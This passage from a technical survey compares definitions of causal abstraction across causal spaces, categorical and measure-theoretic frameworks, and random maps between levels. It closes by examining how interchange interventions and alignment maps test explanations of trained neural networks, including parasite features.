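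For S={B}, the event C=1, and the outcome ω = (0,0,1,0), in which only B₂ is 1, both sides are 0.5 in version 1. In version 2, the left side is 0.3 at this outcome and 0.7 at (0,1,0,0), but the right side must be the same at both because f sends both to (A,B,C) = (0,1,0). The chain's value is 0.5, so the condition fails at both outcomes, and no other value would satisfy it at both.

Allowing κ to be random doesn't help either. Suppose κ still copies A and C but may give B a random value. Let g(b₁,b₂) be the probability of C=1 when someone sets the pair, and h(b) the probability when someone sets B. For the event that B=b and C=1, interventional consistency requires

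$$\kappa(b \mid b_1, b_2)\, g(b_1, b_2) = \kappa(b \mid b_1, b_2)\, h(b).$$

So h(b) must equal g(b₁,b₂) for every b that κ can return for that pair. This is impossible in version 2, because g takes four different values and h takes at most three, since B has only three values. The coin toss that implements do(B=1) does not help, because it maps from the high level to the low level, whereas κ maps from low to high. Buchholz and colleagues mention maps that split a summary variable into several detailed ones, but say these need a dual framework, which they do not develop.

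### Abstractions and the high-level space they determine

A causal transformation is an *abstraction* if ρ is surjective, so every high-level variable has a cluster of low-level ones. It is a *perfect abstraction* if, in addition, κ is a surjective function.

The first condition alone allows degenerate cases. Suppose the high-level space has two binary variables, X and Y, where X is always 0 and Y copies X. Let f send every outcome of version 2 to (0,0), and let ρ send C to Y and everything else to X. Both consistency conditions hold, because setting X or Y to 0 changes nothing at the high level. So f and ρ form an abstraction, even though the two models have nothing in common. They would still do so if Y did not depend on X, because no low-level outcome corresponds to X=1.

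One of the paper's lemmas describes how far such maps determine the target. If the same pair (κ, ρ) is a causal transformation into two spaces with the same outcomes and events, those spaces have the same P². The two spaces' causal kernels also agree, except on a set of outcomes with probability 0, for interventions on variables in the image of ρ and events about such variables. The paper states this for interventions on any variables, but its proof covers only those in the image. In the degenerate example, the outcomes with X=1 have probability 0, so the lemma does not determine the kernels there.

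A perfect abstraction determines its target. Given a low-level causal space and surjective maps f and ρ, at most one high-level causal space makes the pair (f, ρ) a causal transformation. Such a space exists if, for every S, the low-level kernel for ρ⁻¹(S), restricted to events expressible at the high level, depends only on the high-level values of S. For finite spaces this condition is also necessary. It resembles Otsuka and Saigo's causal homogeneity, but applies to every causal kernel instead of a single mechanism. A modeller therefore needs to choose only f and ρ. They yield the chain's eight kernels in version 1 but no causal space in version 2.

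The same test works for Brownian motion. For the path up to time 2, let ρ send all times up to 1 to a variable X₁ and all later times to X₂, and let f record the positions at times 1 and 2. If we set the path up to time 1, the position at time 2 is normally distributed, with mean equal to the position at time 1 and variance 1. Setting the later part leaves the earlier part unchanged. The high-level space is thus an ordinary chain with X₂ = X₁ + noise, although the low level has uncountably many variables. If X₁ recorded the position at time ½ instead, no high-level space would exist, because two paths can agree at time ½ and differ at time 1.

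Perfect abstractions also survive interventions. Suppose someone gives whole clusters a distribution Q¹. Applying f to Q¹ gives the matching high-level intervention, and f and ρ still form a perfect abstraction between the two resulting spaces. In version 1, choosing all four settings of the pair equally often gives B the probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and both levels then predict P(C=1) = 0.5. If the intervention also changes how the variables it sets affect one another, those new kernels must not distinguish settings that f merges. (The paper imposes this condition on all low-level events, which would rule out any intervention on the pair. The proof needs it only for events that the high level can express.)

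### Inclusions and products

An *inclusion* places a system inside a larger one. In the simplest case, the larger system is the product of the original space and a second, unrelated space. The kernel κ keeps the original values and draws the new ones from the second space's distribution. Since neither part of the product affects the other, each is a source of the other.

The added variables may also be causes or effects of the original ones. For example, Buchholz and colleagues start with two variables X and Y and add a mediator and a common cause. They prove that for any acyclic SCM, the causal space on a subset of its variables has such a map into the causal space on all of them. Here κ draws the added variables from their conditional distribution given the original ones.

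That conditional distribution can be wrong after an intervention. For example, the space of an observer who models only A and C can be included in version 2. When A=0 and C=1, κ gives B₁=1 a probability of 0.57, because C=1 is evidence about B₁. If someone *sets* A and C to these values, the correct probability is 0.2. The definition accepts this inclusion because interventional consistency covers only events about the original variables. If it also covered the added variables, the two conditions would contradict each other here, since interventional consistency would require 0.2 and distributional consistency 0.57.

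### What happens to effects and sources

Under a perfect abstraction, coarsening can remove an effect but cannot create one. If the cluster of U has no causal effect on the cluster of V, then U has no causal effect on V at the high level. If U has an active effect on V at the high level, then the cluster of U has an active effect on the cluster of V. An active effect at the low level may disappear at the high level, and always does if the high-level space has only one outcome. Low-level sources remain sources at the high level, but a high-level source need not correspond to a low-level one.

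An inclusion keeps active effects, but it can reveal a dormant effect that the smaller system lacks. The paper's example, with a misprint corrected, is

$$X = N_X, \qquad M = X + N_M, \qquad Y = M - X + N_Y.$$

In the system of X and Y alone, X has no effect on Y because its direct influence cancels its influence through M. In the full system, raising X while holding M fixed lowers Y by the same amount.

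### Which maps compose

The composition of two causal transformations is also a causal transformation if the first is an abstraction. An inclusion followed by an abstraction is not always one, as Buchholz and colleagues show with three normal variables. The running example has the same problem if an observer models only A, B₁ and C, and we include this space in version 1 and then sum B₁ and B₂ to get B. The inclusion draws B₂ from its distribution given A, B₁ and C, so for A=0 and B₁=1 the combined map gives B=2 with probability 0.31 if C=1 and 0.05 if C=0. But ρ sends only B₁ to B, and in an admissible map the value of B therefore cannot depend on C, so the combined map is not admissible.

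The proof uses the assumption about the first map only to ensure that the second map never merges an added variable with an original one. Two inclusions therefore also compose if each is injective on variables.

Causal spaces form a category when the maps are abstractions, but not when all causal transformations are allowed. The composite of two abstractions is an abstraction, composition of kernels is associative, and the identity is the map that leaves every outcome and variable unchanged. Perfect abstractions form a smaller category for the same reasons. Buchholz and colleagues leave a category-theoretic treatment to future work.

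The category of probability spaces in Fritz's *A synthetic approach to Markov kernels* is too coarse a basis for a category of causal spaces. Its morphisms are the kernels that satisfy distributional consistency, and two kernels count as the same if they differ only with probability 0. If a variable D always copies A, outcomes in which they differ have probability 0, but setting D can produce them. Two kernels that differ only on these outcomes would be the same morphism, although one might satisfy interventional consistency and the other not.

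### Comparison with the τ-based definitions

Buchholz and colleagues consider their maps more general than exact transformations because κ can be random and because inclusions count. They write that the two notions coincide where both definitions apply, but this needs qualification. A perfect abstraction between SCMs is an exact transformation if the allowed interventions set whole clusters, but an exact transformation need not be a perfect abstraction. For example, if the only allowed interventions are "do nothing" and do(A=a), version 2 has an exact transformation to the chain but no perfect abstraction. The falling object from the first section is not a case of perfect abstraction either, because both energies depend on its mass and ρ can assign mass to only one of them.

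Perfect abstraction is closer to constructive abstraction. The sets ρ⁻¹(S) are the clusters, and admissibility splits f into one function per high-level variable. Interventional consistency is the equation that Lorenz and Tull require for every S. The two definitions are the same for finite acyclic models when τ is surjective and every variable is an output and belongs to a cluster. Causal spaces also allow cycles and continuous time, but they have no mechanisms and so offer nothing like mechanism-level abstraction.

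The definitions differ in how they treat variables that the high level ignores. Constructive abstraction allows a leftover cluster for them, but ρ must map every low-level variable to a high-level variable. This requirement is sometimes harmless. For example, in the variant of version 1 where D copies A, and C reverses whenever A and D differ, D can go into the cluster of C. High-level interventions on C then set D too, but D affects nothing outside that cluster.

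Sometimes a variable that the high-level model omits does not fit in any cluster. In Lorenz and Tull's example, W determines Z, Z determines X and Y, and the high-level model omits Z. Let W be a coin and let every other variable copy its parent. If ρ puts Z with W, an intervention can set W to 0 and Z to 1, and X and Y then follow Z instead of W. If ρ puts Z with X, setting that cluster changes Y, although X has no effect on Y in the high-level model. The same happens with X and Y exchanged if ρ puts Z with Y. Inclusion avoids this problem because it maps the space of W, X and Y into the full space. One can then describe a constructive abstraction with leftover variables as a pair of maps out of the space of relevant variables, instead of a single map from the low-level space to the high-level one: an inclusion into the low-level space and an abstraction to the high-level space.

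Beckers and Halpern's constructive abstraction also constrains the noise. A constructive abstraction implies perfect abstraction if it has no leftover cluster and the high-level noise has the matching distribution. The converse fails because the chain in which a single number determines B given A is a perfect abstraction of version 1 but not a uniform transformation.

Beckers and Halpern objected that a convenient choice of probabilities or allowed interventions can hide real differences between models. Buchholz and colleagues reply that this cannot happen in their framework, because interventional consistency doesn't involve P and covers all interventions. The degenerate abstraction above is a counterexample, and perfect abstractions only partly escape the objection. Suppose C equals 1 after the setting (0,1) if U_C ≤ ½, and after (1,0) if U_C > ½. With uniform noise, C equals 1 with probability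 0.5 after either setting, as in version 1. If U_C were at most ½ only 30% of the time, the probabilities would be 0.3 and 0.7, as in version 2. The abstraction therefore depends on a coincidence in the noise distribution, which a causal space builds into its kernels. Anyone using the high-level model in a new population, where the noise may differ, still has reason to examine the equations.

### Later work

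Some measure-theoretic work on abstraction leaves out interventions. *An Algebraic Framework for Hierarchical Probabilistic Abstraction* (Upreti and Belle, 2025) defines hierarchies as directed acyclic graphs with a probability space at each node and a measurable function along each arrow. Each function must carry the lower distribution to the higher one, a condition called distributional consistency. Unlike a single pair (κ, ρ), a hierarchy can branch into several abstract spaces or merge several spaces into one.

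Without causal kernels, the chain is an equally good abstraction of versions 1 and 2. Upreti and Belle's Alzheimer's disease example uses two branches for cognitive therapy and medication. But a function that carries the untreated population's distribution upwards summarises only untreated patients, so it cannot represent what either treatment would do. Their definition of a sequential hierarchy is also very strict, because every event must keep its probability when the function maps it upwards. Adding B₁ and B₂ violates this, since (0,1) has probability 0.185 but maps to B=1, which has probability 0.37.

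Machine learning researchers have used products of causal spaces. *Measure-Theoretic Anti-Causal Representation Learning* (2025) is about predicting a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms, using data from several environments. Both this paper and *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* combine the environments' causal spaces into a product. In a product, the environments do not affect one another, which suits separate hospitals, for example. The product does not imply that the environments share any mechanism, so a method that relies on shared mechanisms has to assume them separately.

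*A fine-grained look at causal effects in causal spaces* proposes an alternative to abstraction maps that defines effects for events in the detailed space, such as "this text is about politics", without a second model. An event has an active effect on another if setting the chosen variables to their values in some outcome of the first event changes the probability of the second. In version 2, C=1 has probability 0.46 without intervention. Setting (B₁,B₂) to (0,1) lowers this to 0.3 and setting it to (1,0) raises it to 0.7, so the event B₁+B₂=1 has an active effect on C=1. This approach can describe a system that has no perfect abstraction to the chain, but it does not provide a smaller model for predicting C from B.

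## When the map between levels is itself random

Chance can enter an abstraction in three places. The mechanisms can be random, as in any causal Bayesian network. The map τ from low-level to high-level values can be random, for example if an instrument sometimes misreads A. The map from a high-level intervention to its low-level implementations can also be random, like the intervention kernels in FinMod. The categorical definitions all allow random mechanisms, but the definitions based on natural transformations mostly require τ to be an ordinary function.

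### Why τ has to be deterministic

Suppose an instrument misreads A with probability 0.1. Two independent readings disagree if exactly one is wrong, which has probability 2·0.1·0.9 = 0.18, while two copies of a single reading always match. So copying A and then reading each copy differs from reading A once and copying the result.

A natural transformation must commute with copying, so Lorenz and Tull require τ to be deterministic. One can then pull τ through a whole diagram, past every box and copy, so equations for the individual boxes imply an equation for the diagram.

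The running example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Let the high-level model be A→C, without B, and let τ misread A with probability 0.1. The low-level probabilities of C=1 are 0.26 when A=0 and 0.66 when A=1. A high-level mechanism that gives C=1 a probability of 0.21 after a reading of 0, and 0.71 after a reading of 1, matches both:

$$0.9 \cdot 0.21 + 0.1 \cdot 0.71 = 0.26, \qquad 0.1 \cdot 0.21 + 0.9 \cdot 0.71 = 0.66.$$

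The equation holds for this box but not for a diagram that also outputs A. Under do(A=0), the low-level model produces C=1 with probability 0.26, and the instrument then misreads A with probability 0.1, so a reading of 1 together with C=1 has probability 0.1·0.26 = 0.026. On the high-level route, the misreading comes first and the model computes C from it, which gives 0.1·0.71 = 0.071. No other mechanism fixes this, because after a reading of 1, the probability of C=1 would have to be 0.26 if A was really 0 and 0.66 if A was really 1.

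The equations fail because C depends on A and not on the reading. A modeller who cares about misreadings can make the reading a separate low-level variable, with A as its parent. τ can then output A, the reading or both, and still be a deterministic function. The definition of the kernel κ between causal spaces allows it to be random, but interventional consistency puts much the same limit on it.

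### Kernels from high to low

Englberger and Dhami also define an abstraction whose maps run the other way. For each high-level variable X, a kernel ε_X sends each value of X to a distribution over settings of its cluster, and applying τ_X to the result must return the original value. Let m_X be the high-level mechanism for X and ι(m_X) the low-level diagram that corresponds to it. In place of the earlier τ-based equation for each mechanism, the definition requires

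$$\iota(m_X) \circ \varepsilon_{\mathrm{pa}(X)} = \varepsilon_X \circ m_X.$$

On the left side, one starts from high-level values of the parents, fills in the details at random, and runs the low-level mechanisms. This must give the same distribution as running the high-level mechanism and then filling in the details of X. Englberger and Dhami call this an *effect-focused* abstraction.

Englberger and Dhami show that ε_X must be the observational distribution of the low-level settings given the high-level value, at least for values with positive probability. In FinMod, by contrast, a modeller may always implement do(B=1) with the low-level setting (1,0) and accept the resulting error.

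They also prove that, for a low-level setting x and a high-level setting p of the parents,

$$P_L(x \mid p) = P_L(x \mid \tau(x))\; P_L(\tau(x) \mid p).$$

Statisticians call τ a *sufficient statistic* in this situation. The parents affect how likely each high-level value is, but once that value is known, they carry no further information about the details.

Version 2 of the running example meets the effect-focused condition. Given B=1, the settings (0,1) and (1,0) are equally likely whatever A is, so ε_B assigns each of them probability ½. For A=0, applying ε_B to the high-level probabilities (0.64, 0.32, 0.04) recovers the low-level probabilities (0.64, 0.16, 0.16, 0.04), and the same works for A=1. The equation for C also holds, because ½·0.3 + ½·0.7 = 0.5, but the τ-based equation for C still fails.

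Neither condition implies the other. Suppose B₂ equals 1 with probability 0.3 instead of 0.2 when A=0. Then (0,1) has probability 0.24 and (1,0) has probability 0.14, so given B=1 they are still equally likely when A=1 but not when A=0.

| Model | τ-based condition | Effect-focused condition |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | holds | holds |
| Version 2 | fails | holds |
| Version 1 with altered B₂ | holds | fails |
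| Version 2 with altered B₂ | fails | fails |

In the last row, P(C=1 | B=1) is 0.45 when A=0 and 0.5 when A=1, so even the observed distribution of A, B and C no longer fits the chain. Englberger and Dhami point out that, apart from coincidences between the two mechanisms, a coarsened chain keeps its form only if either all the settings in a group have the same effect on C or A does not affect their proportions within the group.

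These conditions hold under different changes to the system. The τ-based condition concerns how C responds to the pair, so it still holds after any change in what produces B₁ and B₂. If B₁ gets stuck at 0, version 1 still gives P(C=1 | B=1) = 0.5, whereas in version 2 the probability falls to 0.3, since B=1 now always means (0,1). The effect-focused condition concerns how the pair responds to A, so it still holds after any change to the mechanism for C, because averaging the new mechanism's output over the coin toss always gives a suitable high-level mechanism.

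Englberger and Dhami see a use for a random map when low-level parts differ from one another but respond alike. In their version of Beckers and Halpern's voting example, the modeller groups 100 voters so that, given the number of yes votes in a group, the two advertisements provide no information about who cast them. Suppose two voters decide independently, and an advertisement raises one voter's probability of voting yes from 0.2 to 0.5 and the other's from 0.5 to 0.8. If exactly one of them votes yes, the probability that it is the first voter is 0.2 with or without the advertisement, because the advertisement multiplies both voters' odds by 4. Adding 30 percentage points to each probability isn't enough in general. If the first voter went from 0.1 to 0.4 instead, the probability that a single yes vote came from that voter would be 0.10 without the advertisement and 0.14 with it.

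### Two children of one variable

The argument against a random τ also applies to ε. Copying B=1 and then tossing a coin for each copy gives two different settings half the time, while tossing once and copying the result always gives two identical settings. Read literally, the definition of ε as a natural transformation between functors that preserve copying would rule out every random ε. The definition is useful only if we read it as one equation per mechanism, as in the calculations above.

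But the high-level model as a whole can be wrong even when each mechanism satisfies its own equation. Add a variable D to version 2 that copies B₁, and let the high-level model give B two children, C and D. When B=1, D equals 1 half the time, so the new mechanism passes the test, and all the others still do. Under do(B=1) with a fair coin, C and D are both 1 with probability ½·0.7 = 0.35 in the low-level model. The high-level model treats C and D as independent given B, so it predicts 0.5·0.5 = 0.25.

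C and D are correlated because both depend on the same coin toss, which the high-level model does not contain. FinMod's error detects this problem because it compares joint distributions, and it equals 0.174 under do(B=1). The problem cannot arise under the τ-based condition, because every setting with B=1 must have the same effect on C, so C carries no information about which setting occurred.

### When averages are good enough

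The τ-based condition is *pointwise* and must hold for every low-level setting, whereas the effect-focused condition is *averaged* and must hold only when the settings occur in the proportions given by ε. In version 2, (0,1) and (1,0) have opposite effects on C, but the high-level model shows only a small rise in the probability of C=1, from 0.46 to 0.5. The rise would be the same if (0,1) always prevented C and (1,0) always caused it. An averaged condition therefore puts no useful limit on how far a single implementation can depart from the high-level prediction.

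Whether this matters depends first on where people intervene. If they change B by acting on A, sufficiency guarantees the right proportions. Whatever they do to A, half of the cases with B=1 will have the setting (0,1), and C will equal 1 in half of them. If they set B₁ and B₂ directly, sufficiency doesn't guarantee these proportions. The high-level prediction for do(B=1) then depends on how people carry out the intervention, which can't be learned from observing A, B and C.

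Whether an average is enough also depends on who uses it. It is enough for a health authority that counts cases, but it is a poor guide for someone who can choose between the implementations, because it hides that one helps and the other harms. A new method of setting B can also change the proportions without anyone noticing. A pointwise abstraction is safer in these situations, and if none exists, the modeller can split B=1 into two values.

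### One kernel for many interventions

A random map causes fewer problems when it translates only finished outcomes, not the inputs of a mechanism. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Giampouras and colleagues, 2026) uses such maps to carry causal conclusions from one population to another. For example, a trial may show that a therapy works in a city, and doctors may want to know its effect in a rural region with a different age distribution. The two populations have the same variables, graph and interventions, so nothing is coarsened, but some known mechanisms differ. The classical theory of *transportability* provides a way to check, separately for each causal question, whether the available data determine the answer in the new population.

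Felekis and colleagues ask instead for one Markov kernel K that works for every intervention i on a chosen list:

$$K \circ P_{\mathrm{source}}^{\,i} = P_{\mathrm{target}}^{\,i}.$$

The definition must use the same kernel for every intervention, because if each intervention had its own, kernels that ignore their input and draw from the target distribution would always satisfy it. In the strictest version, K consists of one kernel per variable and does not alter variables whose mechanisms stay the same.

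For example, let version 2 be the source, and let the target differ only in C, which equals 1 with probability 0.18, 0.34, 0.66 or 0.82 for the four settings of the pair. A kernel that flips C with probability 0.1 turns the source into the target under every intervention on A, B₁ and B₂. No function of C's value could do this. The list of interventions must not include do(C=1), because the kernel would sometimes flip the value that the intervention fixed. No kernel on C turns the target back into the source, because it would have to remove noise.

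Their main theorem on exact kernels shows how to build K one variable at a time, with parents before children. After each step, the variable just translated must have the target's conditional distribution given its translated parents, or keep its fixed value if the intervention set it. K works for the whole list exactly when every step succeeds. The theorem assumes that each variable stays independent of earlier ones given its parents during the construction, but this excludes no kernel that would have worked. For variables with finitely many values, each step is a set of linear equations. If there are hidden common causes, the steps apply to groups of variables linked by those causes, and an intervention must set either all or none of the variables in a group whose mechanism differs.

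An exact kernel may not exist even when two populations differ in a simple way. Suppose A equals 1 with probability 0.6 in the target and 0.5 in the source, and everything else is the same. Let the list contain "do nothing", do(A=0) and do(A=1). The source's observed distribution is an equal mixture of its two interventional distributions. Kernels preserve mixtures, so K must map it to an equal mixture of the target's two interventional distributions. But the target's observed distribution mixes them in proportions of 0.4 and 0.6, so no exact kernel exists. Each question about the target is still easy to answer. For instance, P(C=1) is 0.4·0.26 + 0.6·0.66 = 0.5. Felekis and colleagues use the term *compatibility gap* for this difference between answering each question and finding one map for all of them.

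They therefore focus mostly on approximate maps for linear models. The modeller specifies how far the target's mechanisms and noise may be from the source's, and an algorithm learns the map with the smallest worst-case error over all such targets. A further theorem turns bounds on this error into an interval around the translated answer, and the interval contains the true answer for every target within the specified distance. The experiments use deterministic linear maps, so they do not test the benefit of random kernels.

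One experiment has two variables and a hidden common cause, a case where the classical theory gives no formula for the effect. With an allowed shift of 0.2 in either direction, the narrower of two intervals ended at 1.72, below the true value of 1.80. When the researchers also supplied the expected shift, set to its true value of 0.5, the interval contained the true value in all five repetitions. But that interval was 3.2 wide, and intervals based on some badly wrong expected shifts also contained the true value.

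In a six-variable model of lung cancer, supplying the direction of the shift gave an error of 0.286 for small shifts, compared with 0.716 for leaving the source unchanged. Without a direction, leaving the source unchanged was better, with an error of 0.034 against 0.046 for the best learned map.

Felekis and colleagues also used 247 observations from streams in Portland to predict how tree cover affects dissolved oxygen in another stream, Fanno Creek. The sharper intervals contained the reference values for all four levels of tree cover when the allowed shift was at least 2, which was enough to include the actual difference of 1.165. Choosing the allowed shift by how well the map fitted 100 observations from Fanno Creek gave 0.2, and the intervals then contained none of the four values. The reference values came from a fitted linear model because nobody had changed the tree cover experimentally.

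## What the general theory adds when a trained network is analysed

Researchers who study a trained neural network know all its equations. They can set any activation (the value of an artificial neuron) and rerun the computation, so they never have to infer an effect from observations the way one does in the smoking example. But they don't know which simple algorithm, if any, the network carries out, or which activations represent the algorithm's variables.

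The categorical papers mainly offer these researchers a vocabulary. Lorenz and Tull list definitions, theorems and first steps with quantum circuits as their contributions, but no experiments on trained networks. Rischel and Weichwald illustrate their theory with air conditioners and cholesterol. Englberger and Dhami describe training a *sparse autoencoder* as a search for a natural transformation. The autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as combinations of a few features from a long list.

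The experiments below come from a separate line of work that uses ordinary functions. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) give this work a formal basis that covers sparse autoencoders, steering and most other tools for explaining networks. The extra generality of the categorical and measure-theoretic definitions is useful here only if it solves a problem that arises in these experiments.

### How researchers test an explanation

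In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) study language models that add two-digit numbers. A simple algorithm for this has a variable called the carry, which is 1 if the ones digits sum to more than 9. An interchange intervention, like the one for quantum circuits, can test whether part of a layer represents the carry. One records that part's activations on a *source* input without a carry, such as 18+11, and inserts them into the run on a *base* input with a carry, such as 27+64. If that part represents the carry, the answer changes from 91 to 81.

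The relevant part rarely consists of whole neurons. Researchers therefore apply an *alignment map* φ, an invertible function on the layer's vector of activations h, and swap some coordinates of φ(h):

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\text{chosen coordinates of } \varphi(h_{\text{source}}),\ \text{other coordinates of } \varphi(h_{\text{base}})\big).$$

*Distributed alignment search* trains φ so that the network's answers after such swaps match the algorithm's. The usual score is *interchange-intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of new base–source pairs on which the two answers agree.

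### Does the analysis need random mechanisms?

A single run of a network deterministically turns an input into a probability for each possible output. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) take the most probable output as the answer, so their analysis needs only functions. They leave random models to future work. A computer also stores each activation with finite precision, so finite sets suffice in principle.

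Randomness enters when a language model generates text, because it samples each word and then takes that word as input. Comparing only the most probable words can hide a large discrepancy. If a model gives the algorithm's word a probability of 0.9 at each of ten places, the most probable word matches every time, but all ten sampled words match with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Markov kernels keep track of these probabilities, but a researcher can also treat the random numbers used for sampling as noise terms, as in an SCM, and work with functions again. Random inputs are even simpler to handle, since they add a distribution at the start of the diagram and leave the rest deterministic.

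### Averages and worst cases

Approximation gives a stronger reason to use the general theory. No real network matches an algorithm perfectly, and an explanation may go from neurons to features and then from features to an algorithm, so it would help to know how the errors of the two steps combine. Rischel and Weichwald's composition theorem bounds the combined error, but it applies to their transformation error, which measures the worst case, whereas interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is an average.

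Interchange interventions fit their framework well. Setting the carry to 1 means drawing a source at random from the problems with a carry, so the choice of sources is an intervention kernel. Suppose a test gives an IIA of 99%. If 1 in 100 sources gives a wrong answer for every base input, the low-level route produces the right answer with probability 0.99, and

$$\mathrm{error} = \sqrt{H(0.995) - \tfrac12 H(0.99)} \approx \sqrt{0.0454 - 0.0404} \approx 0.07.$$

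If the swap instead always fails on 1 in 100 base inputs and never on the others, the error is 1, because the high-level model allows interventions on the input and the two levels never give the same answer for those base inputs. Two steps of the first kind have a combined error of at most 0.14, while the bound for two steps of the second kind is 2, twice the largest possible error.

Random testing can't rule out the second case. If 10,000 random pairs produce no failure, a researcher can be 95% confident that the swap fails on fewer than 0.03% of pairs, but the transformation error could still be 1. Two-digit addition has only 8,100 base inputs, so a researcher could test each one and report the lowest accuracy. This would improve on IIA, but it is impossible for ordinary prompts.

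Average errors can also be added across steps, but only if the test of the lower step uses the interventions that the upper step needs. Swapping coordinates from two inputs can create activations that no input produces, so if a researcher has checked the features only on ordinary inputs, even 99% accuracy at each step is little evidence of how accurate the whole chain is.

### Any algorithm can fit

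Before measuring an error, one has to choose φ. Sutter and colleagues prove that if φ can be any invertible function, the test excludes almost nothing. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- There are at most countably many inputs.
- Different inputs lead to different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some activations lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to compute the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
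- The network solves the task.

Then for *any* algorithm that solves the task, some φ makes every interchange intervention agree. A swap usually combines coordinates in a way that no single input does, and φ⁻¹ can send this new combination to any activations not already in use, including ones from which the rest of the network produces the answer the algorithm requires. The spare neurons record the input and earlier variables. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that this is an extreme form of overfitting and that the theorem does not guarantee that anyone could learn such a map from limited data.

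Their experiments show that training can find maps that come close. In the first task, a network with three layers of 16 neurons receives four vectors and decides whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" are both true or both false. One algorithm computes the two equalities and then compares them. With rotations as alignment maps, IIA for this algorithm falls sharply in the third layer, which suggests that the equalities are harder to find there. With flexible nonlinear maps, IIA is nearly perfect in every layer. Even for an untrained network with random weights, the most flexible map reaches more than 80%.

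The second task uses Pythia, a family of small open language models. A text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends with "Kristi gave it to", so the next word should be "Juana". The algorithm's only variable records the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn the task, but nonlinear maps reach an IIA of 100% on randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model starts to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, yet an eight-layer alignment map gives near-perfect IIA from the start. With rotations, IIA follows the model's accuracy much more closely, though it is still sometimes higher.

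Not every algorithm fitted in practice. One that copies the first vector and then computes the answer stayed near chance level (50%) with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their maps, because the activations seem to contain the first vector.

### Restricting the map from outside

One response is to require φ to work on new kinds of input. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the IIA of their nonlinear maps was low. The earlier tests had also used new texts, but with names seen in training, so an ordinary held-out set is not enough. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* makes the related point that the distribution used to learn an abstraction affects how well it generalises. But a new test set only extends the range of inputs on which the explanation has been checked. The LessWrong post *A small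 foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability* points out that one can always construct another model that agrees on all tested inputs and breaks the abstraction on a new one.

Another response is to allow only linear maps. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard report that small recurrent networks represent some variables nonlinearly, but that nobody had found a nonlinear causal variable in a pretrained large language model. If that is still true, the restriction loses little. They also note that this debate is part of a wider question about which operations on a network should count as evidence for an abstraction.

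The workshop slides *Theoretical Linguistics Constrains Hypothesis-Driven Causal Abstraction in Mechanistic Interpretability* respond to the 2025 result by proposing that linguistic theory should supply the structures to look for. That would leave fewer algorithms to test, but even a sensible algorithm can fit for the wrong reasons.

*Parasite Features* shows how this happens with linear maps. Suppose a layer contains a number c, which is 1 for problems with a carry and 0 for others but has no effect on the answer. It also contains a number s, which is 0 for every ordinary input. Setting s to 1 adds 10 to the answer, and setting it to −1 subtracts 10. Now choose the linear map

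$$\varphi(c, s) = (c,\ s - c)$$

and swap only the first coordinate. For 27+64, the coordinates are (1, −1). Replacing the first by 0 gives (0, −1), which means c=0 and s=−1, and the answer falls from 91 to 81. For 18+11, the coordinates are (0, 0). Replacing the first by 1 gives c=1 and s=1, and the answer rises from 29 to 39. Every swap gives the algorithm's answer, so IIA is 100%, although the network never uses c.

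Sutter and colleagues call this a *parasite feature*, and they found one in the language model Llama-3.1-8b. Rotations had failed to find the carry in this model, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates found it. Removing the two-dimensional plane this method used only reduced the model's accuracy on these additions from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.12% on average. If the model relied on this plane for the carry, one would expect a far larger drop, since 45% of two-digit additions have a carry. Sutter and colleagues caution that a network can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

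They also looked for a rule that no competent model should follow, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural. The same type of map made Pythia-1b appear to follow this rule, which shows that a high score can come from connecting two unrelated directions.

### Would a categorical condition exclude these maps?

Mechanism-level abstraction looks like the best candidate because it distinguishes models that agree under every do-intervention on the high-level variables. The parasite feature meets its condition on clusters for deterministic models, which is that no other variable's cluster may belong to R(X), the set of low-level variables needed to compute X from its parents. In the carry algorithm, the input determines the carry, and the two together determine the answer. Computing the carry's coordinate from the input requires only earlier layers, and computing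 the answer from the input and the carry requires the remaining coordinates and the other layers. None of these belong to another variable's cluster.

The condition is stricter for the equality task, where the algorithm's output depends on the inputs only through the two equalities. If the aligned coordinates don't fill the whole layer, the other coordinates usually provide a path from the inputs to the output that bypasses both equalities, so the condition fails. But the condition also excludes explanations that are correct in practice, because it counts every connection in the network, however weak. It would be more useful after a researcher has removed the unimportant connections.

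A change of coordinates can also satisfy the condition trivially. In the equality task, the first layer is h = Wx, where x contains the 16 input numbers and W is a 16×16 matrix. If W is invertible, the linear map φ = W⁻¹ recovers the inputs. We can then assign the first eight coordinates to the first equality and the last eight to the second, and define τ to check whether the vectors are equal. If the network solves the task, this is a mechanism-level abstraction under all three versions of the condition. But the first layer has not computed either equality, because τ computes both, so the abstraction is correct but shows only that the network gives the right answers.

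Monoidal structure doesn't rule out nonlinear maps either. Englberger and Dhami consider two concepts that correspond to perpendicular directions in a plane rather than to single neurons. A functor that preserves products exactly cannot represent this, so they use one that preserves them up to an invertible map φ. If the category allows nonlinear functions, φ can be a nonlinear map as well as a rotation. The network's layers are nonlinear, so the category has to include such functions, and the modeller must restrict φ separately.

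*Lax* functors, which Englberger and Dhami propose for networks with more concepts than neurons, are even more permissive, because the map from concept values to activations no longer has to be invertible. For instance, three concepts could correspond to three directions in a plane, 120° apart. These directions sum to zero, so setting all three concepts to 1 gives the same activations as setting them all to 0. A lax functor can describe this situation, but it doesn't identify the right directions.

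Composition makes it harder to restrict the map. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes that one can combine an exact transformation with any invertible change of the low-level variables, provided the interventions change accordingly. So if a network has an exact transformation to an algorithm, a scrambled version of the network has one too. A theory that accepts all such changes and allows them to be composed provides no basis for preferring one set of coordinates. Exactness therefore does not determine where the network represents each variable, as the paper also points out.

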